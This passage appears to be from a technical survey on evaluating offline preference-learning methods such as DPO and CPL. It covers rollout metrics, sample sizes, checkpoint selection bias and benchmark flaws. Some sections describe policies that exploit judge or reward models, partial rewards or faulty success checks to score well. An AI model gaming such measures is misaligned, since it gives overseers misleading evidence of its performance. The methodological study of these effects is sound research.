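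| Dataset | P-IQL | Preference Transformer | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, medium-expert | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |

CPL won clearly on one dataset and lost badly on Walker medium-replay, the dataset mentioned earlier whose labels followed planned rules. On the other two, it scored slightly below Preference Transformer, whose Hopper result varied by about 10 points. Each medium-expert dataset had only 100 human labels, and each medium-replay dataset had 500. To get more use from these labels, Hejna and colleagues first trained a model to predict which of two whole segments the person would prefer, then trained CPL on its predictions. A poor score could therefore come from the predictor as well as from CPL.

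### Language models and weaker substitutes for the true reward

Most language-model tasks have no program that computes the true reward, so researchers substitute either a judge model, which compares two responses, or a "gold" reward model, a learned network that they treat as the true reward in the experiment. Both are weaker evidence than a simulator's reward because they have errors and biases that a policy can exploit to score well.

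The most direct comparison of loss with performance is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024). They trained Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which apply different losses to the same margin $m$. IPO's loss is $(m-1)^2$, and SLiC's is the larger of 0 and $1-m$. They tried seven values of $\beta$ and asked GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with human-written ones in the dataset.

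Neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implied reward on preference pairs predicted the win rate well. There was little or no correlation with DPO and SLiC, and a weak positive one with IPO that came entirely from model size. Larger models fitted the preferences better and also wrote better summaries, but the relationship disappeared among models of the same size. Pooling models of different sizes can therefore make an offline measure look more useful for choosing a checkpoint than it is.

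More training often made the summaries worse. When $\beta$ was small enough for the policy to move far from the reference policy, the win rate usually peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data, then fell as the KL divergence kept growing. This problem was worst for the smallest model and milder with IPO. The IPO result fits the shape of its loss, which rises again when the margin exceeds 1, while the DPO loss keeps falling.

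Rafailov and colleagues described the rise and fall with a formula that earlier work had fitted to policies trained on a learned reward model and scored by a gold one:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL divergence from the reference policy}}.$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants, and $R$ peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ fit about as well. The data support a peak but do not determine the exact shape of the curve. The peak is hard to use in practice because fitting $a$ and $b$ requires win rates for policies on both sides of it.

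As the probability of the preferred summaries fell, the win rate first rose and then dropped, so this probability wasn't a simple guide to the win rate either. Rafailov and colleagues conclude that some fall in probability is necessary for improvement. The correlation alone doesn't prove that, but it is a reason not to stop a run as soon as the probability of preferred responses begins to drop.

### Why online training can beat offline training on the same preferences

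Other work compared offline methods with online ones, which train on responses from the current policy. Tang and colleagues (2024) ruled out several explanations for the advantage of online methods and concluded that feedback on the policy's own responses is more useful in itself. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) doubt that this can be the whole explanation. The feedback comes from a reward model whose information about human preferences all comes from the same fixed dataset that offline methods use, so sampling more responses cannot add to that information.

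They sharpen the puzzle by proving the equality mentioned earlier for matching reward and policy classes. Suppose the reward model can represent exactly those rewards that have the form $r(x,y) = \log \pi(y \mid x)$ for some policy in the class. Fitting it to the preferences gives a reward $\hat r = \log \hat\pi$, where $\hat\pi$ is the policy that direct training with the same loss would have found. Reinforcement learning then looks for the policy with the highest expected $\hat r$ plus an entropy bonus, and the solution is

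$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\hat r(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{\hat r(x,y')}} = \frac{\hat\pi(y \mid x)}{\sum_{y'} \hat\pi(y' \mid x)} = \hat\pi(y \mid x).$$

The denominator is 1 because the probabilities of all responses sum to one, so the two-stage method produces the same policy as the direct one. This holds for any amount of data and any coverage if the optimisation is exact. A version of this result with a reference policy also assumes that the policy class contains the best policies.

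To see where practice departs from the theorem, Swamy and colleagues kept everything except the training data as similar as they could. The task was again Reddit summarisation with Pythia models. The policy and the reward model started from the same checkpoint and learned from the same human preferences, and the reward model had only one extra layer, which produced the score. The offline and online versions both used DPO. For each prompt, the online version sampled 25 summaries from the policy, ranked them with the reward model, and trained on the best and worst as a pair.

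GPT-4o judged online DPO clearly better than offline DPO across three training runs. Both versions trained for the same number of steps, so extra training did not explain the difference. A round of online DPO also improved a policy that had already finished offline DPO, without any new human labels.

Swamy and colleagues checked whether the online policies had only learned to score well with GPT-4o, the judge. They computed a second score without a judge, combining how well the policy fits the human preference data with its KL divergence from the reference policy. The round of online DPO improved this score too, in agreement with the GPT-4o results. The score cannot be computed from the dataset alone, because the KL divergence is estimated from the policy's own samples.

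They then tested two other explanations for the gap. The first was that offline methods fail to stay close to the reference policy. However, both versions had the same regulariser, and HyPO's KL penalty had closed only part of the gap. The second was that the additional samples make optimisation easier, even if they contain no new information. More samples should then help further, but nearly tripling the number of prompts for online DPO barely changed the win rate.

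A third explanation is that reward models make better use of varied data than policies do. The human comparisons covered summaries from many policies, so Swamy and colleagues built a narrower dataset of summaries from a single model, with GPT-4o choosing the winners. Online DPO still improved the offline policy. GPT-4o also judged the final summaries, so a mismatch between the labeller and the judge cannot easily explain the gap. Of these language-model tests, this one is the closest to a simulator whose reward is used for both labelling and evaluation.

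Swamy and colleagues also compared three kinds of reward model on held-out preferences. A separate reward model predicted them best. A model that scores a summary by summing the log-probabilities of its tokens did worse, and DPO's implicit reward did worst. Each model then picked the best of $N$ summaries from a fixed policy. As $N$ grew, the models' ranking by win rate came to match their ranking on held-out preferences exactly.

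Held-out accuracy was therefore a good guide here, while Rafailov and colleagues found it nearly useless. This is probably because the model here only had to pick the best of $N$ summaries written by another policy, which is the same kind of task as ordering a held-out pair. In the earlier study, the trained policy had to write the summaries itself. Held-out accuracy may thus help predict how well a model ranks behaviour but be of little use for predicting how well it produces behaviour.

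Swamy and colleagues favour an explanation close to that of Shi and colleagues, that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. On this account, a network can learn a simple reward model from limited preferences, and reinforcement learning then only has to consider policies that are best for some simple reward, whereas offline training searches among all policies. They found that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked summaries about as well as one of the same size, and that a much larger one was no better. This is consistent with their explanation, but larger reward models would also fail to help if the preference labels were too noisy for the extra capacity to be useful.

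## How to run the online test

Running rollouts takes only a short program, and most of the work is in choosing how to set up the test. Several of these choices can change the result by more than the difference a paper reports, and a researcher who makes them after seeing scores may unintentionally favour the new method. Writing them down beforehand, in roughly the order below, is safer.

### The policy and the question

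Running more episodes with a single checkpoint is enough to show whether that policy opens the drawer often enough to use. Finding out whether CPL beats behaviour cloning on a dataset requires several training runs of each method, because each run produces a different policy.

The test also needs a rule for picking a checkpoint, such as taking the last one or the one that does best on held-out recordings. *Beyond Reconstruction* (2026), a comparison of ways to encode a robot's actions, uses the checkpoint that best predicts recorded actions. This rule has the advantage of not using the true reward, but it may miss the best policy because offline measures tracked performance so unreliably in the experiments above.

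### Return, success rate and normalised score

Return is the most direct choice, since its average estimates $J(\pi)$. The trouble is that simulator designers often add partial rewards to make a task learnable, and a policy can live off those. Suppose the drawer task pays 10 per step once the drawer is open, 5 per step while the gripper hovers at the handle, and 1 per step otherwise. A policy that hovers for all 500 steps collects 2,500. Another policy opens the drawer after 100 steps in 40% of its episodes and wanders in the rest, which gives

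$$0.4\,(100 + 4{,}000) + 0.6\,(500) = 1{,}940.$$

The policy that never opens the drawer has the higher return. If the simulator also ends the episode as soon as the drawer opens, the successful policy stops collecting reward and looks even worse.

Success rate avoids this and is easy to read, but it is coarse. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Binary Success* that a policy that completes 90% of a task and one that never moves both score 0%. A graded score can therefore tell policies apart on hard tasks when success rate can't. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) compares policies pretrained on many tasks with policies trained on one. On five difficult simulated tasks, success rates separated the two kinds of policy on three, and the share of milestones reached separated them on four.

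Anyone who reports a success rate has to define success. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveyed 113 papers on robot hands. Of these, 98 stated a success criterion, and no two criteria were the same. One paper required the hand to hold an object 10 cm above the table for 20 seconds, and another required half a second.

D4RL's normalised score rescales return so that tasks with different rewards can share a table:

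$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{J(\pi) - J_{\text{random}}}{J_{\text{expert}} - J_{\text{random}}}.$$

If a random policy returns 100 and the expert 3,100, a return of 1,600 becomes a score of 50. A policy that collects more reward than the reference expert scores above 100, as CPL did on Walker with 109. The formula doesn't change which policy ranks first on a single task, but it affects averages across tasks, because a task where the expert barely beats random behaviour gets a lot of weight. An extra 50 units of return adds 1.7 points in this example, but would add 50 points on a task where the expert and the random policy were only 100 apart.

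Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2022), in *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, argue that a policy trained on recordings of weak policies should not be expected to match an expert. They instead divide its return by that of the best policy that collected the data. If that policy returned 1,600 and the new one returns 1,850, the D4RL score is only 58, but the new policy has achieved 116% of the best recorded policy's return. The second figure seems more informative for judging preference training. The raw return should be reported with either figure.

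The code that decides success can be wrong too. In *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language-model agent compare task instructions with the success-checking code in three recent manipulation benchmarks, then build simulated states where the two might disagree. They found 61 defects in 49 of the 142 tasks. Forty counted incomplete work as success, and 21 rejected work that satisfied the instruction. Rescoring released policies with repaired code changed the verdict on up to 9.1% of a policy's episodes, though no ranking changed. Success rates on single tasks changed much more. On a bell-pressing task, one policy's success rate fell from 95% to 20% because its gripper usually stopped above the bell without touching it, while another policy kept all its successes.

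MetaWorld was not among the three benchmarks, but the same kind of error can affect tests of preference-trained policies. Designers typically check success-detection code on expert demonstrations, and a policy that has drifted away from the recorded behaviour is more likely to reach states nobody checked. Watching a few dozen successes and failures on video takes little time and helps catch these errors. It also helps to count a success only if it lasts for a second, as the repaired code does, so that a falling object isn't counted as placed.

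### When the coded reward isn't what the labellers wanted

A scripted labeller's preferences are computed from the coded reward, so that reward is the right target. When people supply the labels, the coded reward is only the simulator designer's idea of what people want. For example, labellers may prefer an arm that moves gently, while the coded reward depends only on whether the drawer opens. A policy that learned to move gently could then score below a jerky one, even though it learned the labellers' preference correctly.

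However, when a policy trained on human labels scores low, the coded reward isn't always at fault. Gao, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which a risky action leads to a good state 10% of the time and a bad state 90% of the time, while a safe action always leads to a neutral state. The dataset has four comparisons, and in three of them the preferred segment is one where the gamble paid off. Every label is right about the outcome shown, but a reward model that sums step rewards learns to favour gambling. Rollouts would expose this because the trained policy would usually reach the bad state. Its coded reward would be low, and the labellers would presumably be unhappy with it too.

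People can help separate the two cases. They compare pairs of rollouts, one from the trained policy and one from a baseline, without being told which is which. If they prefer the trained policy's rollouts but the simulator scores those rollouts lower, the coded reward is more likely to be the problem.

### Start states, episode length and actions

Start states should be new draws from the same distribution as the recordings, unless the question is about generalisation. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* follows this rule in simulation and gives every policy the same seeded start states, so that no policy gets an easier set. The task version has to match as well. Hejna and colleagues randomised the arm's starting position in MetaWorld and made the goal visible to the policy. Neither is the default, so their success rates aren't comparable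 with results on the standard tasks.

Testing a policy from a narrow range of start states can inflate its score far more than testing it from one particular sample of a broad range. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) replaced the fixed start states of LIBERO, a popular manipulation benchmark, with new ones from the same generator. Over 10,000 rollouts per policy, success rates changed by less than a percentage point. CALVIN, another benchmark, always starts its test episodes with the blocks in the same poses, although training covered a range of poses. When the researchers drew the test poses from that range, one policy's average fell from 4.17 completed tasks out of five to 3.14.

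Two hundred episodes should also mean 200 start states. *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges* (2026) splits the variance of a score into a part from the sampled configurations and a part from repeated trials on each. In a simplified form, with $K$ start states and $J$ episodes from each,

$$\operatorname{Var} = \frac{1}{K}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{start}} + \frac{B}{J}\right),$$

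where $\sigma^2_{\text{start}}$ measures how much the success rate differs between start states and $B$ is the average variance of a single episode from a given start. More repetition shrinks only the second term. Suppose a policy succeeds half the time overall, with a standard deviation of 30 points between start states. Then $\sigma^2_{\text{start}} = 0.09$ and $B = 0.16$. Two hundred different starts give a standard error of 3.5 points, while ten starts repeated 20 times each give 9.9.

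Repeated test runs can be exact copies of each other. *Act on the Low Frequencies* (2026) describes a LIBERO setup in which the policies were deterministic and the test program fixed the environment's seed at 0, so changing only the evaluation seed would have replayed every episode exactly. A tester can catch this problem by checking that two supposedly different episodes differ.

The time limit can change how policies rank. *HandsOn* (2026) scored eight policies under limits from one to three times a typical slow expert's duration, and 12 of the 28 pairs changed order between the shortest limit and the longest. One policy led another 14.6% to 8.3% at the shortest limit but trailed it 24.9% to 29.1% at the longest. Running every episode to the longest limit of interest takes little extra effort, since the same episodes also give the results for shorter limits.

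The test can either sample actions from the policy or always take the most likely one. The definition of $J(\pi)$ uses sampled actions, and sampling tests the whole distribution that the preference loss shaped. Taking the most likely action removes noise, and many robot controllers work that way in use. The two rules can give very different results. The earlier policy with probabilities 0.475, 0.475 and 0.05 took the irreversible third action at least once in about 92% of 50-step episodes when it sampled, but it never does so if it always takes a most likely action. For the policy with 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the effect is reversed, because always taking the most likely action means taking the bad one every time. The main reported result should use whichever rule the policy will follow in use. Running both is a good idea when episodes are quick to run, because a large gap between the results suggests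 that the policy has spread probability onto harmful actions.

Some policies output a block of future actions at once, so the tester has to set how many of them the robot executes before the policy receives a new observation. *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (2026) reports that one checkpoint succeeded 71.2% of the time on LIBERO when it re-planned every five steps, and 65.9% when it executed all 50 actions before re-planning.

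### Baselines

A success rate of 50% is hard to interpret by itself. In the MetaWorld recordings of Hejna and colleagues, the policies that collected the data succeeded 55.6% of the time at bin picking and 34.4% at sliding a plate. A trained policy that succeeded 50% of the time would be worse than its own data at bin picking but well above it at sliding a plate. So the first comparison to make is with the average return or success rate in the dataset, which requires no rollouts.

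Beating the dataset is a low bar, though, because a policy that merely imitates these recordings can do it by averaging out the noise in their actions, without learning anything from the preferences. Behaviour cloning on all the data shows how much of the improvement comes from this averaging.

Cloning only the preferred segments is a stronger baseline because it uses the labels, though only as a filter. If DPO or CPL can't beat it, lowering the probability of the rejected segments has added nothing. In Hejna and colleagues' version, the policy first clones all the segments and then only the preferred ones. Their other baseline, cloning the best episodes, uses the hidden reward, so it is only a reference point and couldn't be used offline.

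The last baseline is the reference policy, and comparing against it shows whether preference training helped or hurt. When preference training starts from a clone of the whole dataset, as CPL's did on MetaWorld, the reference policy and the first cloning baseline may be the same network. If the baseline trained for fewer steps than the preference-trained policy, it should also get the remaining steps, or extra training alone could explain the gain. All baselines need the same start states, time limit and action rule as the trained policy. Training on deliberately wrong labels is a further control, used to diagnose a result.

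### How many episodes

Each episode either succeeds or fails, so with $n$ independent episodes the standard error of a success rate $p$ is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For 200 episodes and a rate of 50%,

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{200}} \approx 0.069,$$

so the 95% interval is about ±7 points. Comparing two policies takes many more episodes, because both scores are uncertain. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between $p_1$ and $p_2$ at the 5% level, each policy needs about

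$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

episodes. For a 5-point difference near 50%, this is $7.84 \times 0.5 / 0.0025$, or about 1,570.

| Episodes per policy | 95% interval at 50% success | Difference detected with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | ±20 points | 40 points |
| 100 | ±10 points | 20 points |
| 200 | ±7 points | 14 points |
| 390 | ±5 points | 10 points |
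| 1,570 | ±2.5 points | 5 points |
| 9,800 | ±1 point | 2 points |

Recent guidance is consistent with these figures. *RoboLab* (2026) recommends at least 100 episodes per task when comparing policies on individual tasks, since 10 episodes leave an interval of about ±30 points. *Physical AI* (2026) estimates that distinguishing a 60% success rate from 70% takes about 356 trials per policy. This is slightly below the table's 390 because outcomes vary less when success rates are further from 50%.

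The ± formula is unreliable for success rates near 0% and 100%. For example, it gives an interval of ±0 for a policy that succeeds in 20 episodes out of 20. *Physical AI* recommends Wilson or exact intervals for such rates, and Wilson's formula gives a lower limit of 84% in this example. *Memory Without Curation* (2026) uses a Bayesian alternative. Starting from a uniform prior, $s$ successes in $n$ episodes give the distribution $\text{Beta}(s+1,\, n-s+1)$ for the true rate, and the lower limit in this example is nearly the same. For returns, which aren't yes-or-no, the standard error is the sample standard deviation of the episode returns divided by $\sqrt{n}$.

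Two policies can differ significantly even when their confidence intervals overlap, so the interval to report is the one for the difference between them. With 200 episodes each, for example, rates of 50% and 60% have 95% intervals of roughly 43–57% and 53–67%, which overlap. But the difference of 10 points has a standard error of 4.95 points, so it is just significant at the 5% level.

Running both policies from the same start states can make that interval much narrower. Suppose only the new policy succeeds from 10% of the starts, only the baseline succeeds from 5%, and both have the same outcome from the rest. The difference is still 5 percentage points, but its variance per start is now $0.15 - 0.05^2 = 0.1475$ instead of about 0.5. Detecting it takes about 460 starts instead of 1,570. This reduction depends on the same starts being hard for both policies, and it shrinks when sampled actions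 make each episode noisier.

Checking a paired comparison requires the outcome of every episode, which papers rarely report. Using only published averages, Jiang and colleagues could confirm statistical significance for only 19.8% of claimed records on LIBERO. Some of the others may also be significant, but the averages aren't enough to tell.

Comparing several policies calls for a stricter significance threshold. A trained policy and three baseline policies make six pairs, and testing all of them at the 5% level gives a good chance of finding at least one difference that isn't real. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so the threshold for each of the six is about 0.8%. If only the comparisons with the trained policy matter, there are three tests and the threshold is about 1.7%.

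Researchers often run some episodes, look at the result, and run more if it is unclear. With an ordinary test this raises the false-positive rate above 5%. Snyder and colleagues describe a test that allows it. A running total $X$ starts at 1, and after each pair of episodes, one from each policy,

$$X_n = X_{n-1}\,\big[1 + \xi\,(r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}})\big],$$

where the scores $r$ lie between 0 and 1, and the method sets $\xi$, also between 0 and 1, using earlier pairs only. If the new policy is no better, $X$ doesn't grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. One can therefore stop and declare an improvement the moment it does. With $\xi$ held at 0.5, a pair in which only the new policy succeeds multiplies $X$ by 1.5, and eight such pairs without a reverse are enough. In their experiments the method saved up to 70% of the rollouts that a fixed-size test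 needed. The saving is largest when the policies are far apart. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025), which tests a similar procedure for binary success, settled an easy comparison in fewer than 40 rollouts instead of 500, but the harder ones took five to ten times as many as the easy one.

### Why more episodes don't replace training runs

Suppose five training runs of the same method, tested on 200 episodes each, succeed 40%, 48%, 55%, 60% and 62% of the time. Pooling the 1,000 episodes gives 53% with an interval of ±3 points. That interval is valid for these five policies, but not for a sixth run or for the method's average success rate. The sample size for estimating the method's average is five, because each run counts as one sample. The standard deviation of the runs is 9.1 points, and Student's $t$ interval for the average, which allows for the small sample,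 is ±11 points.

The runs differ because of random initial weights and the order of the training data, among other things. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls a result from one seed an anecdote. Testing the same network repeatedly is no substitute for training with more seeds. *LeapBot-JAC* (2026) notes that its four evaluation rounds of 50 trials don't count as four training seeds.

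With $K$ runs and $n$ episodes each, the variance of the overall average is about

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{K} + \frac{p(1-p)}{Kn}.$$

If training runs differ by a standard deviation of 10 points, the mean of five runs with 200 episodes each has a standard error of 4.7 points. Ten times as many episodes would reduce it only to 4.5. Spreading the original 1,000 episodes over 20 runs would reduce it to 2.7, but would require training 15 more policies. CPL and behaviour cloning need so little compute on low-dimensional states that training more policies is often the better use of computing time.

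Pairing also works for training runs. *What Transfers from Judging Grasps?* (2026) compares two training recipes using three seeds, with the same seed and data order for both recipes in each pair. The gains were 1.6, 1.9 and 1.9 points, which give an improvement of 1.8 ± 0.4 points if the runs are treated as pairs and 1.8 ± 1.7 if they are not. Three pairs are still very few, and the narrow interval depends on the gains being roughly normally distributed.

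The same reasoning applies whenever outcomes share a cause. If a simulator isn't reset between jobs, a dropped object can also spoil the next job. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026) therefore says that the analysis must either use the whole run as the statistical unit or account for the dependence between jobs.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommends the interquartile mean for results across many tasks. This is the average of the normalised scores from all runs on all tasks, pooled together, after the lowest and highest quarters are dropped. For the scores 0, 5, 60, 62, 64, 70, 75 and 300, the interquartile mean is 64. The ordinary mean is 79.5, mostly because of the single 300. The median, 63, also resists outliers, but it takes more runs to estimate reliably. In experiments with 100 runs of each of five algorithms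 on 26 Atari games, a reliable median required about 50 to 100 runs.

A stratified bootstrap gives the interval for the interquartile mean. It resamples each task's runs with replacement, keeping the number of runs the same, and computes the interquartile mean of the resampled scores. After thousands of repetitions, the interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of these values. On the Atari games, this worked well with ten runs per task but gave intervals that were too narrow with three. On a single task with few runs, the bootstrap has few scores to resample. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes the bootstrap its default but notes that it needs more data, and recommends Student's $t$ where the distribution of scores suits it. With five runs on one task, it is probably best to report the $t$ interval and list all five scores.

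The interquartile mean has a drawback for preference training in particular, because it can hide collapsed runs. If a method collapses in one run out of five, as might happen when a policy drifts far from its training data, all the collapsed runs can fall in the lowest quarter of scores, which the calculation drops. Agarwal and colleagues also recommend plotting the share of runs that exceed each score, which would show the collapses. Counting the runs that end below the reference policy is a simpler way to detect them.

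### The best checkpoint looks better than it is

If eight checkpoints all have a true success rate of 50% and a researcher tests each on its own 200 episodes, each score has a standard error of 3.5 points. The largest of eight independent, normally distributed errors averages 1.42 standard errors, so the best score will average about 55%. The extra 5 points come entirely from reporting the highest score, and they are as large as the difference that took 1,570 episodes per policy to detect.

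The best checkpoint's test score tends to overstate its true success rate, and the bias grows with more checkpoints and fewer episodes per checkpoint. A CPL run on MetaWorld has 100 checkpoints, each tested on 25 episodes. If every checkpoint had a true success rate of 50%, the best would score about 75% by chance. Hejna and colleagues averaged the scores of neighbouring checkpoints before taking the peak, which removes most of this bias.

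Real checkpoints differ in quality, so picking the one with the highest score also brings some real improvement. If the true rates of the eight checkpoints vary with a standard deviation of 3.5 points, the same as the test noise, the winner's score will be about 7 points above the average checkpoint. Roughly half of that lead is real and the rest is noise, but the researcher can't separate the two from the score alone.

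Reporting the maximum over evaluations has distorted published comparisons. Agarwal and colleagues found that CURL, an algorithm for learning Atari games from images, appeared to beat an older algorithm called DER because CURL's results were reported this way. When they evaluated DER the same way, it scored far above CURL's reported result.

To correct for this, the researcher runs the chosen checkpoint again on new episodes, with start states that weren't used to choose it, and reports only the new score. In the example with eight equal checkpoints, the second score would average 50%. The retest takes another 200 episodes and gives a valid confidence interval for that checkpoint. For a claim about a training method, the researcher repeats both the choice and the retest in every training run and averages the retest scores. The same procedure applies to the baselines, because a method that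 can choose from 100 checkpoints has an advantage over one that reports its last.

### When the true reward enters the tuning

Fresh episodes correct the score but not the way the researcher chose the policy. In offline preference learning, the true reward is supposed to reach the learner only through the labels. A researcher who trains with $\lambda$ at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 and keeps whichever policy opens the most drawers is also using the true reward to select the policy, even though the network never saw it in training. The same problem arises when the researcher uses rollouts to choose $\alpha$, $\beta$, the learning rate or when to stop training.

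If online returns are used to choose the policy, the result is no longer purely offline. It shows how well the method does for someone who can try several policies in the environment first, which can be very different from how well it does for someone with one attempt. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov reanalysed published results for Hopper, where CQL, an offline reinforcement learning algorithm that learns from rewards, had been run with 30 settings. The best setting returned 2,832, and the average across settings was 1,773. Someone with a real robot and one attempt should expect a return closer to the average. The comparison with behaviour cloning was also uneven, because behaviour cloning had been run with only three settings.

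To keep the true reward out of tuning, one can tune on other tasks and then freeze the settings, or choose them by held-out preferences, with all the weaknesses of that measure. Using the same settings for every task leaves much less room for fitting the true reward than choosing separate values for each. Hejna and colleagues, for example, used $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.1$ on all six MetaWorld tasks.

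Tuning with rollouts is also legitimate if the researcher reports it and gives every method, including the baselines, the same number of tries. This number, the online evaluation budget, should include every policy whose true score the researcher looked at before choosing one, even those from abandoned, unreported runs.

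## How to tell why a policy scored well or badly

A policy trained from preferences can score well in rollouts even when the preferences contributed nothing. If the recordings show good behaviour, a policy that stays close to them will score well whatever the labels were. Bad scores are ambiguous too, because a policy that drifted from its data can have the same low return as one that learned misleading labels perfectly.

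### Good scores from empty rewards

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, checked whether D4RL's datasets could reveal a bad reward model. On each dataset, they trained policies with the true rewards, with every reward replaced by the dataset's average, and with every reward set to zero. The table gives some of the returns for Advantage-Weighted Regression (AWR), an offline reinforcement learning algorithm, averaged over three seeds. A "medium" dataset comes from a partly trained policy, and "medium-replay" contains all the data collected while training such a policy.

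| Dataset | True reward | Average reward | Zero reward | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 | 18 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 1,046 | 1,127 | 955 | 18 |
| Half-cheetah, medium | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 | −286 |
| Half-cheetah, expert | 468 | 511 | 493 | −286 |
| Medium-sized maze | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 |
| Highway merging, random | 160.3 | 85.2 | 85.6 | 117.0 |

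On both Hopper datasets, policies trained with a constant reward scored slightly better than policies trained with the true one. In the maze, where the recorded agent travelled between random goals, policies trained without the true reward scored worse than random actions.

AWR imitates the recorded actions, giving each one a weight of $e^{A/\tau}$, where $A$ is its estimated advantage and $\tau$ is a constant. If every reward is zero, every advantage is zero and every weight is 1, so AWR becomes behaviour cloning. But a Hopper episode ends when the robot falls, so a constant positive reward gives longer episodes a higher return, and AWR imitates them more. This probably explains why the average reward did better than the zero reward on Hopper but made little difference on half-cheetah, whose episodes all have the same length.

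The half-cheetah expert result is weaker evidence, because AWR learned little from that dataset with any reward. Even with the true reward, its return was only 468, compared with 4,096 on the medium dataset.

To choose datasets for their own experiments, Shin and colleagues measured how much return the true reward adds:

$$\text{degradation} = 100 \times \frac{\max(J_{\text{true}} - J_{\text{best}},\, 0)}{J_{\text{true}} - J_{\text{worst}}}.$$

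$J_{\text{best}}$ and $J_{\text{worst}}$ are the highest and lowest returns among the average-reward, zero-reward and random policies. Degradation is 86% on the medium-sized maze and 2.5% on half-cheetah medium. Only five of the 17 datasets reached the 20% threshold.

### Why wrong rewards can work

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, went further by replacing the true rewards with zeros, random values between 0 and 1, or the negated true rewards. They trained about 16,000 policies with five offline algorithms. On Hopper's medium dataset, the ATAC algorithm scored 84.8 on D4RL's scale with the true reward, and 94.0, 92.3 and 91.5 with the zero, random and negated rewards. Behaviour cloning scored 53.3, so imitation alone can't explain these results.

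Their explanation combines a property of the algorithms with a property of the data. Many offline algorithms are pessimistic about behaviour outside the dataset. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves

$$\max_\pi V^\pi_{\tilde r} \quad \text{subject to } \pi \text{ staying within the recorded states and actions},$$

where $\tilde r$ is whatever reward the dataset contains and $V^\pi_{\tilde r}$ is the policy's expected return under it. They call this incentive to stay within the data the survival instinct. For example, suppose a wrong reward gives −1 for every recorded step, the discount factor is 0.99, and the algorithm assumes that leaving the data is worth −200. A policy that stays within the data forever collects −100. One that leaves after ten steps gets about −190, so staying is better even though every recorded step looks bad.

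The data must also favour good behaviour. Recordings of Hopper stop when it falls, so a policy can stay within the data for a long time only by not falling. Recorded episodes in the medium dataset lasted 457 steps on average, but ATAC trained with the negated reward kept the robot up for 998 of a possible 1,000 steps. Half-cheetah episodes never end early because of a fall, and wrong rewards did much more harm there. On its medium-expert dataset, which mixes partly trained and expert behaviour, ATAC scored 91.5 with the true reward and between 41 and 46 with the wrong ones, while cloning scored 67.9.

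The true reward did help the wrong-reward policies somewhat. Li and colleagues used true scores from rollouts to tune each algorithm separately for every dataset and type of reward, although they reported results on new seeds. When training with wrong rewards, they also removed the transitions in which Hopper or Walker fell. When they removed these transitions but trained with the true reward, ATAC's scores changed little, but those of IQL, the algorithm that most of the two-stage preference methods above use, fell sharply. On Hopper's medium-replay dataset, IQL's score dropped from 61.0 to 6.1, so its low scores with wrong rewards there may come from the missing transitions.

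### Does this apply to DPO and CPL?

The proof covers ATAC, the related algorithm PSPI, and several others with explicit pessimism. It doesn't cover IQL. Li and colleagues found that IQL is only sometimes pessimistic enough to do well with wrong rewards.

The theory fits DPO and CPL less well, because neither estimates what will happen after an action, so neither can penalise an action for leading to states outside the data twenty steps later. CPL's bias regulariser favours recorded actions, but Li and colleagues point out that behaviour cloning does too, and it still fails to stay within the data when recordings were cut short. The survival instinct therefore probably doesn't apply to direct preference objectives. Bias in the data can still help them, since a CPL policy that begins as a clone of good recordings may score well even if it learns little from the labels.

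Four datasets often used with human labels illustrate the problem. The table compares Li and colleagues' results with the earlier human-label scores for CPL and the two-stage P-IQL.

| Dataset | Cloning | IQL, zero reward | IQL, negated reward | P-IQL, human labels | CPL, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, medium-expert | 103.0 | 106.2 | 70.7 | 99.9 | 109.2 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 19.3 | 15.5 | 0.2 | 71.6 | 48.3 |
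| Hopper, medium-expert | 53.6 | 52.8 | 94.5 | 88.6 | 109.1 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 26.7 | 16.5 | 3.5 | 60.2 | 72.4 |

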